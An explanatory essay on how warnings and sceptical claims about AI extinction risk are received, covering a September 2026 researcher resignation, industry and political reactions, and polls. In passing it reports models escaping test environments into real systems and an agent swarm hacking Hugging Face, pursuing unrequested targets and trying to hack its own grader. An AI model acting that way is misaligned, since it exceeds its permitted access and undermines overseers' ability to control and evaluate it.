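# How contrarian claims about AI risk are received and dismissed in public debate

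## What makes a claim about AI risk contrarian

Some researchers warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Others, many of them also researchers, answer that such warnings overstate the danger, are poorly founded or direct attention to the wrong problem. Both groups have at times held the minority view. Audiences have believed them, argued with them, ridiculed them or ignored them, often for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their arguments. Explaining these reactions requires more consistent terms than the debate supplies, because participants tend to use words like "fringe" and "mainstream" to discredit their opponents.

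A *warning* is a claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A *sceptical claim* is a claim that such warnings are overstated, badly founded or misdirected. Either is a *contrarian claim* if it goes against the prevailing view of a particular group at a particular time, so the term is meaningful only when the group and time are known.

### Contrarian to whom, and when

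The statement that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years is close to one Evan Hubinger posted on X in September 2026. Hubinger leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) at Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies. He gave "more than 10%" as a personal estimate, CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. People in the field call a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a similar catastrophe their *p(doom)*.

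The statement was unusual among Americans in the spring of 2023. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated from a poll that April that 9% of the population thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. By mid-September 2026, in a Politico poll that The Blaze covered in *Poll* (2026), 17% of US adults thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The second poll set no deadline, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the 10% figure would have surprised most Americans in 2023, while many would have agreed with it in 2026. The change differed by political group. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

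The same statement seems to be ordinary inside Anthropic. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher there, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction and that senior staff generally worry more than junior staff, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September warnings, said that many people at OpenAI, his previous employer, had not taken the stakes to heart to the same degree. So "AI developers" may be too broad a category. This evidence comes from a few people who share the worry and is weaker than a staff survey would be.

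Among academics the statement is contested. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, summarises the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment: the median was 5%, the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. An answer of 10% is twice the median and well below the mean. A group that scattered hardly has a prevailing view to go against. (The question had no time limit either, so "within ten years" makes the statement stronger than anything these researchers assented to.)

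Which view counts as contrarian can even reverse with the audience. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at most mental work. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that, before the talk, the median listener put the chance of human extinction or disempowerment between 40% and 60%. In that audience, a person who said 10% would have been the sceptic. The result can't be generalised to other people, because the listeners had chosen to attend and the question told them to assume that companies would carry on largely unimpeded.

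Whether a claim is contrarian also depends on exactly what it says, and in practice that shifts. As Axios pointed out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), "doom" means literal extinction to some people and something wider, such as the collapse of civilisation, to others. A milder claim can have majority support while a stronger one is eccentric. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, within a few months of the poll in which 9% thought such an extinction moderately likely within the decade. Someone can therefore make a warning look like common sense by quoting the first figure, or cranky by quoting the second, without misreporting either. A warning's popularity in any of these groups is only indirect evidence of whether it is true.

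### Four positions

Most of what people say in this debate falls near one of four positions.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the same institute, hold the most severe form of the view that extinction is a serious and near risk. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states its thesis. They argue that a system very good at pursuing some goal, and indifferent to people rather than hateful, would use up or push aside what people need to live. The argument depends on whether the goals of a superintelligent system would drift from human ones by default, and on whether anyone would get a second try at correcting them. Hubinger is much less certain of extinction, and his estimate leaves most of the probability on survival. He belongs here because of the short deadline and because he says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

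Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the risks are serious but manageable. He told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a figure repeated in Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In September 2026 he called on AI companies to slow down because, without countermeasures, the technology could outrun people's ability to control it. The Russian daily Kommersant reported this call, along with his fear that within six to twelve months a swarm of runaway models could seize the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Unlike Soares, he believes that time and effort would make AI safe, and that a careful company should therefore stay in the race. That belief is a forecast about unfinished research, and Hubinger, who runs part of that research, says the company is "not clearly on track".

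Philip Ball, a science writer, thinks present harms matter more. In Prospect he lists some of them, including theft of intellectual property, energy-hungry data centres, lost jobs, and the power that a society infatuated with AI hands to a few firms. He objects to the terms of the discussion and says the numbers are beside the point. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, on the folly of building regulation around "a future fantasy" while the technology already in use goes ungoverned. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) presents a stronger version, drawn from the critics Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, in which the story of an imminent machine takeover serves an ideological function by drawing regulators' attention away from concentrated economic power. The position assumes that attention to extinction takes attention away from everything else,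 an empirical claim that may be false in some cases. For example, the computer scientist Cal Newport, who does not believe in the extinction scenario, responded to the September warnings by asking whether Congress should act against the unsafe systems companies were already building.

Another contrarian claim is that AI is an ordinary technology whose dangers people overstate. Its best-known statement is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. "Normal" is slightly misleading, since their examples of normal technologies are electricity and the internet. They deny that AI is like a separate species, and they expect its effects to arrive over decades because many bottlenecks stand between a capable model and a changed economy. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*,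 Narayanan says "we're not AI skeptics" and calls existential threats a valid thing to worry about. He is not sceptical about the technology, but his thesis is still a sceptical claim about warnings, at least about their timing.

The bottleneck argument looks strongest for benefits, because a hospital or a bank has to reorganise itself before a model is much use to it. It looks weaker for damage. In July 2026 an AI system that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment hacked another company, Hugging Face, without anyone having to adopt it first. Michael Vermeer, who studies security risks at the RAND Corporation, reaches a similar conclusion to the bottleneck argument by different reasoning. He and his colleagues examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate as ways to kill everyone, and judged that each would need human action and face large obstacles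 even then. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes him as saying that extinction forecasts are "better understood as prophecies", since each contains assumptions nobody can test.

Other accounts divide the debate differently. A 2024 article by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues, summarised in the University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024), includes an "effective accelerationist" narrative, which holds that the risks are minimal and that the benefits of rapid development outweigh them. Narayanan and Kapoor would not endorse that view.

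### How the standing of warnings changed

When the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, specialists expected the technology it described to be decades away. He and Vincent Müller had recently surveyed several groups of them for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (reposted in 2025), and the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040. The book was influential, and its opponents answered mostly in blog posts, opinion pieces and on social media. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), hardly any scholars had worked out the opposing case systematically even a decade later. For years, then, readers could find long books on one side and mostly short pieces on the other, which made the sceptical case look weaker than it may have been.

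In 2023, prominent people in AI joined the warnings about its risks. An open letter asked for a six-month pause in AI experiments, though *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes that no pause followed. That May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern AI, left Google to speak freely. The same month, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. After that, nobody could fairly call the worry foreign to the field, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, places the extinction claim outside the "Overton window", the range of positions a politician can safely hold, for most of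 this period.

In 2025, the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and the bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares made the claim more specific. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. In September, Coxon resigned, Hubinger backed him, and within about two days senators from both parties were talking about the risk. Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier occasions since 2023 when more senior people had said much the same thing. By then the warning had become much more respectable, though its content had changed little.

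### Accepting, rejecting, dismissing

A listener can accept, reject or dismiss a contrarian claim. *Rejection* is disbelieving a claim after considering the reasons given for it. *Dismissal* is setting a claim aside without considering those reasons, for example because of who made it. Both lead to a "no" in a poll, so distinguishing them requires finding out whether the person considered the reasons.

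Coxon's case includes examples of acceptance, rejection and dismissal. Hinton accepted Hubinger's figure of more than 10% as "not unreasonable" when the BBC's *Newsnight* asked him about it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected Coxon's warning after examining it. His *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) separates what was true in Coxon's statements from what was speculative, and what Coxon was placed to know from what lay outside his expertise. It concludes that viewers need not fear extinction by 2030. Marcus also describes people, apparently on the political right, who spread falsehoods about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and painted him as a Democratic operative. These attacks are dismissal because they have no bearing on what AI can do. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes dismissal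 by mostly left-leaning critics, who were "reflexively saying, I don't buy it" and attributing the whole thing to scare tactics.

Responses to claims about AI risk often mix rejection with dismissal. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, argues that the fear concerns a narrow class of software, namely agents with hacking tools and few safety checks that run for days without supervision, and that companies could simply stop building them. He adds that agents built on language models will not become superintelligent on their own. These arguments reject the claim for reasons a reader can check. He also guesses that the companies pursue such agents out of a quasi-religious ideology of technological salvation. The guess may well be correct, but it explains why people hold a belief, not whether the belief is true. A reader who remembers only the ideology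 has moved from rejecting to dismissing. A cruder form of dismissal counts the unusual lifestyles of people worried about AI against their claims. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*, calls this "the weirdo argument".

People can accept claims about AI risk as unreflectively as they dismiss them. Ball complains that reporters barely examined Coxon's and Hubinger's claims because they assumed the people who make the technology must know best.

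Dismissal is sometimes reasonable, since nobody can investigate every alarming forecast. People have to rely on shortcuts such as the speaker's record, the judgement of those who have looked into the claim, or the history of failed prophecies. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) discusses nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, each of which was predicted to end civilisation, and observes that civilisation is still here. The essay also concedes that every prediction has its own reasoning, which deserves separate evaluation. Moreover, a tally of extinction forecasts could never include a correct one, because nobody would be left to record it. The record therefore justifies some doubt about the next forecast, but less than the unbroken run of failures suggests.

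How people respond to a claim depends partly on *framing*, presenting an issue so that some considerations stand out over others. Inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for great uncertainty. Axios makes the same figure sound intolerable by imagining Boeing's head of safety quoting those odds for the next generation of aircraft just before takeoff.

*Source credibility* is how expert and how trustworthy an audience takes a speaker to be. An audience may see one quality in a speaker and doubt the other. Coxon's three years at OpenAI and Anthropic made him look expert, but the rumour that he was a party operative called his trustworthiness into question.

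*Motivated reasoning* is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one already wants. For example, a shareholder in a chip company might check every warning about AI for errors but accept every reassurance unchecked, while an opponent of the local data centre might do the reverse.

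## The September 2026 warnings and the responses to them

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems without authorisation. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. Many more people took an interest in September, and within six days of one researcher's resignation the US president had posted about the end of humanity.

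### Coxon's post

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from massive amounts of text, images and code, rather than on safety. *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile in Hindustan Times, describes a former mathematics olympiad medallist with barely any online presence, whom a colleague at OpenAI remembered as a "normal researcher". Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his shares would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026).

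Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces Coxon's thread. He wrote that AI companies will soon have superhuman systems able to hack anything and acquire real power. He said that the companies' staff fear these systems but build them anyway, while executives choose milder words for the press. At Anthropic, he said, they build them because they believe that nobody else would act responsibly. He argued that no private company should take that gamble, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He was still optimistic that companies could coordinate.

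The sentence that spread was Coxon's shorter claim that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". A colleague can confirm this claim about what developers think without knowing whether AI is dangerous. Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic, his former employer, compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared the race would push it to do so later.

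Huamani reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, so the number of people was smaller. Axios reported over 115 million views by 9 September, and the newsletter Understanding AI reported over 170 million the following week. According to Gizmodo (2026), Coxon had offered the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted. He then gave interviews to CNN, CBS, Fox News and Wired. The singer Sheryl Crow mentioned him on Instagram, and the gossip site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction. Early sharers came from different political camps. Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic çalışanı Coxon'un istifası, geniş yankı uyandırdı*, a Turkish report, names the billionaire investor Bill Ackman, the former Democratic presidential candidate Andrew Yang, the writer Alex Berenson and the left-wing commentator Krystal Ball. The report also changes "by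 the end of the decade" to "within 10 years", which more than doubles the timeframe.

### Colleagues and politicians

Evan Hubinger replied on 9 September with his estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. He endorsed less of the post than many readers may have assumed. He confirmed what staff believe, but defended Anthropic as trying its best and said he thought the risk from present models was low. He worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. His timeframe was also later than Coxon's, around 2036 rather than 2030.

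Samuel Marks and Joe Benton also backed Coxon. Lichtenberg describes both as Anthropic safety researchers and quotes Benton calling the account "broadly accurate". The Wall Street Journal, however, reports that Benton had left Anthropic in late August for METR, which evaluates AI systems. It also reports that he had been on the same school-age olympiad team as Coxon, so although he was well informed, he was hardly an independent witness.

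Politicians reacted within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister asked for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. The European Commission called for global rules (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). When reporters asked Donald Trump about extinction on 10 September, he said he had no concerns about it. He was worried about losing to China, which he said was about a year behind the United States.

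### The chief executives divide

Dario Amodei joined in on Saturday 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it had become useful for building AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. The attack made him fear that a more capable swarm could seize the internet.

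He also explained that he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could barely act in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling stronger ones. He argued that current models do show what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with access like that of employees, limits on the pace of progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders check what the company does but doesn't slow development. Slowing development depended on rivals and governments.

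Within the day, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he shared Amodei's view and would also admit evaluators, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter, and notes that some readers took the essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing while others thought it far too timid. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. It's not obvious how that would influence his view, since Anthropic might buy less from him if it slowed down.

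Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, disputed the warnings and became more emphatic during the month. On 10 September he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, and that creating a problem is a good way to create demand. He said he admired Coxon's courage, but he questioned his claims. By 19 September he had told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero, although in August he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) treats this as a hardening of his position. The two remarks are logically compatible, because a company can lose control of a system without the world ending. His estimate also addresses only the date Coxon gave, not Hubinger's.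 Two days later he called the AI leaders who gave such warnings irresponsible, in an interview covered in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026). On 23 September he declared "Enough predictions", which Scribner (2026) used as a headline.

Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) pointed out that Huang sells more chips if AI grows without restrictions. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" but was probably also a sincere optimist. Gordon thought Huang would be more credible if he addressed people's fears and explained why they should be less afraid.

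### Trump, Beijing and the accord

On Sunday 13 September Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". On Monday he posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a hoax, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press report, records one post with something like an argument, in which Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. That is a fair reason to wonder about their motives, though it could equally be evidence of their sincerity. The other posts were mostly dismissal. He grouped the warnings with climate change and the Russia investigation, which signalled to his supporters which side to take. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, describes how Trump then telephoned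 Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience over the speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". Stocks slipped that morning as investors considered that a slower build-out would need fewer chips and less construction material.

China's foreign ministry replied to Amodei on the same day. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) also quotes an editorial in the state-run Global Times calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". They were objecting to the part in which Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls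 Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that, from Beijing's side, it is unclear what cooperation on safety would consist of while the United States restricts China's computing power. China did not call the danger a hoax, and the head of its Ministry of State Security had recently called for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

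On 29 September Trump gathered technology executives at the White House, where six companies signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, his new official name for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord has four layers:

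- internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including controls against unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the process.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Its outside auditor resembles a weaker version of Amodei's first step. None of its four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, which probably explains how Huang and Amodei could both sign it. Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility",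 which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads as a declaration that the job was done.

### Why this warning spread

Others had resigned with similar warnings. William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he had lost faith that it would make responsible decisions by itself about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work people can). His testimony did not make extinction a national subject. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote in February 2026 that "the world is in peril", and his warning drew about a million views in 48 hours. Coxon's post drew a hundred times as many in less time.

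One explanation is that the public had changed. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and says the Hugging Face attack and advances such as OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result in mathematics dried the ground. The dates fit, since Sharma resigned months before the attack, Leike and Saunders resigned about two years before it, and Coxon mentioned it in his thread. But the July letter on pacing AI caused no comparable stir, although it came soon after OpenAI's models escaped and its signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. The incidents may have been necessary for a strong public reaction, but they were evidently not enough.

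Lichtenberg gives more weight to anger about data centres. Three trackers found that opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, just as Sharma was leaving. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Governors of both parties who had welcomed the industry moved to pause or restrict it over the summer. This shows that the public was ready to think badly of AI companies, but the polls Lichtenberg cites did not measure whether the people who objected to their electricity bills were the ones who shared a post about extinction. Trump did treat opposition to data centres and fear of extinction as one cause, complaining of a conspiracy against "AI and Data Centers".

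Coxon's wording was also unusually plain. He said who might die and by when. Sharma quoted the poets Rilke and William Stafford and warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one (NE Herald, *'World in peril'*, 2026). Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, which seems wrong, since a reader could take Leike's complaint for a dispute about management. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares had already used plain wording when they put "everyone dies" in the title of a 2025 bestseller, and senators of both parties did not respond within two days.

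Hubinger's support for the post probably did more for the press coverage and the reaction in Congress than for the first surge of views. He replied the day after the post, which had already spread very widely, and by the end of that day it had about two thirds of the views it would have a week later. Hubinger spoke in his own name while still employed to work on the problem, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) treats this corroboration by a colleague, rather than the 10% itself, as the news.

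The congressional elections in November gave politicians a reason to speak quickly, and Republicans were holding their midterm convention in Dallas that week. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a "psyop" timed for the elections. But 2024 was a presidential election year, and neither Leike nor Saunders benefited from the election.

Coxon also had help. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), from a conservative site hostile to him, names three AI safety advocates who reposted him within 15 minutes. He told Fox News that he had not worked with any third parties on going public. The Wall Street Journal gives a slightly different account, in which he decided to leave on his own, then took advice from friends and people in the AI safety community, who quickly amplified him. An exclusive in a national newspaper and a few well-connected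 reposts would matter a great deal to someone with hardly any followers. But the same advocates had been warning about AI for years, and presumably wanted the earlier warnings to spread too.

Some of the difference may be luck. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Whether a cascade begins can depend on small accidents, such as which accounts share a post in its first hour. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so 170 million views are not evidence that Coxon was more right than Sharma.

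One success is not enough to separate these explanations, because nearly all of the proposed causes were present together in September and several were missing from each earlier case. Between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's, the incidents, the public mood, the wording and the help all changed. The July letter is a closer comparison, since the Hugging Face attack had already happened and opinion had already turned against data centres, but it lacked a blunt sentence and a named person giving up a job. This slightly favours the wording and the personal story over the background as explanations. However, a petition for government support differs from a resignation, and luck could explain the difference in response just as well.

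## What polls show about belief in AI extinction risk

The 170 million views of Coxon's post are poor evidence of how many people believed it. Polls are better evidence, but pollsters measure three parts of accepting a warning separately: belief that the risk exists, *salience* (how high the issue ranks among those a person cares about or votes on), and support for action, such as a pause or a safety standard. Someone may think extinction is likely and still vote based on petrol prices, or doubt the risk and still want outside auditors in AI companies.

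### How many people believe it

From 13 to 15 September 2026, within a week of Coxon's resignation, Politico and the research firm Public First asked 2,064 US adults online how great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity. The 63% reported in headlines is the share who saw at least a moderate risk. Politico wrote that these people "say AI could destroy humanity one day", a summary quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. That is accurate, but it groups together people with very different views. The median AI researcher in the survey that Kauk summarised gave a figure of 5%, which a person could reasonably call a moderate risk. The share who saw more than a moderate risk is 37%.

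Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found more concern. When asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38% of the adults polled were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, infers from the 73% who were very or somewhat concerned that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. This must be true in a weak sense, since nobody worries about something they are sure can't happen. But the question's wording, "could potentially", leaves room for people who put the chance at one in a thousand.

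An Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post found a much smaller figure. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% of the 2,545 respondents, interviewed from 9 to 13 October, saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI.

Two polls from before the warnings also asked about extinction. In a poll by the magazine The Argument, 27% of registered voters said that extinction because of AI was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In early April, YouGov (2026) found that 45% of adult citizens were very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

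| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Including milder answers | Strongest answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | published 30 September 2026 | concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | 38% very concerned |
| Politico, via The Blaze | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 adults | risk of AI destroying humanity | 63% | 37% significant risk or almost certain |
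| ABC/Post/Ipsos, via The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October 2026; 2,545 adults | risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | not reported | 33% high risk |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026; 1,099 citizens | concern that AI will end the human race | 45% | 18% very concerned |
| The Argument, via Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | likelihood of extinction because of AI | 27% | not reported |

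In the three polls from September and October, between 33% and 38% of respondents gave the strongest answers, although the pollsters used different wording and scales. So about a third of American adults seem to regard extinction by AI as a serious prospect. Another quarter to a third call the risk moderate or say they are somewhat concerned, and the headline figure depends largely on whether it includes them. The lower figures from the spring might mean that concern grew over the summer, or only that the spring questions were harder to agree with.

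### Wording and answer scales

Quinnipiac and YouGov both offered two degrees of concern and two of unconcern, yet Quinnipiac's total for concern was 28 points higher. YouGov also let people choose "not sure", and 18% did, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Among YouGov respondents who took a position, about 55% were concerned, so the "not sure" option accounts for roughly a third of the gap. Much of the rest may come from the different events the polls described, because something can threaten human survival without ending the human race. Differences in timing and method also complicate the comparison. The polls were nearly six months apart, with Coxon's warnings in between, and Quinnipiac telephones people while YouGov surveys an online panel. People may find it harder to tell an interviewer that they have no idea than to tick a box.

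Two polls from the summer of 2025 avoid the problem of the warnings. At the end of June, YouGov (2025) found 43% of 1,112 citizens concerned about AI ending the human race. About a month later, Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) found 69% of 1,509 adults concerned about AI "dominating humans": 21% extremely, 20% very and 28% somewhat. Verasight offered three degrees of concern but only one of unconcern, "not at all concerned", plus an answer for people unfamiliar with the topic, which 5% chose. A mild sceptic therefore had to choose between "somewhat concerned" and "not at all concerned", while YouGov also offered "not very concerned". Domination is also a lesser fate than extinction, so the 26-point difference can't be put down to the scale alone.

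A condition in the question can also raise the figure. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, reported that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects companies to build proper safeguards could still agree. Quoting the result without its condition would make a view about the need for safeguards look like a forecast.

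Some poll answers are hard to reconcile. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, slightly fewer than the 45% who were concerned about AI doing so a few weeks later. The four-point difference is within sampling error, but concern about technology in general should be much higher than concern about AI alone, because technology also includes nuclear weapons. These are part of the danger that 55% of citizens picked when YouGov (2025) asked for the three most likely causes of human extinction. People probably react to what a word brings to mind, and "technology" may make them think of a phone.

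Android Central (2025) reported that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day, based on an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults. In the same poll, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If most respondents did expect AI to destroy humanity, at least one in ten must have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, since an AI could kill people without being more intelligent than they are, but Yudkowsky and Soares warn about AI that does surpass human intelligence. Some of the people whom a headline counts as accepting their warning have a different danger in mind, or tend to agree with whatever a poll asks.

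Roser compares five surveys that asked about AI in general and finds that their results also depend on the answer options. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, without offering a middle answer, and 55% said more harm and 34% more good. The negative share is similar in both surveys, so the middle answer seems to attract mostly people who would otherwise have been mildly positive. This is only a plausible reading, because the questions differed. All five surveys found more negative than positive views.

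Roser also leaves out all polls of opt-in online panels, which anyone can join. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, whereas Pew found 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel. YouGov's panel is opt-in, so its figures should be treated with caution. But opt-in sampling can't explain why extinction polls disagree so much, because the 73% and the 33% both come from pollsters that Roser accepts as using random samples.

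### Whether September changed beliefs

To test whether the warnings changed anyone's mind, pollsters must ask a question in the same words before and after. The closest match is a question from Reuters and Ipsos. In September 2026, 62% of voters said that AI could endanger humankind, about the same as in August 2025, when the pollsters surveyed 4,446 adults, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that, on a similar question in May 2023, 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation. On this evidence, the warnings hardly changed belief at all.

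Two other series with an earlier reading from the same year ask about harm in general rather than extinction, and they moved little as well:

- Quinnipiac's question about daily life gave 55% "more harm" in a March poll of 1,397 adults and 53% in September. "More good" stayed at 34%.
- Reuters and Ipsos found 39% saying that AI was having a negative impact on society in a poll that ended on 20 September, up from 36% in August. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* points out that this was the highest share since the question began in March.

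The second change, a rise of three points, could easily be chance. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives the September poll, of 1,277 adults, a margin of error of three points, and the margin on the difference between two polls of that size is about four points.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) points the other way. It reports an Economist/YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September that asked how serious the risks of AI are. The question covers job losses and fake videos as well as extinction, so concern could rise even if belief in extinction risk did not change.

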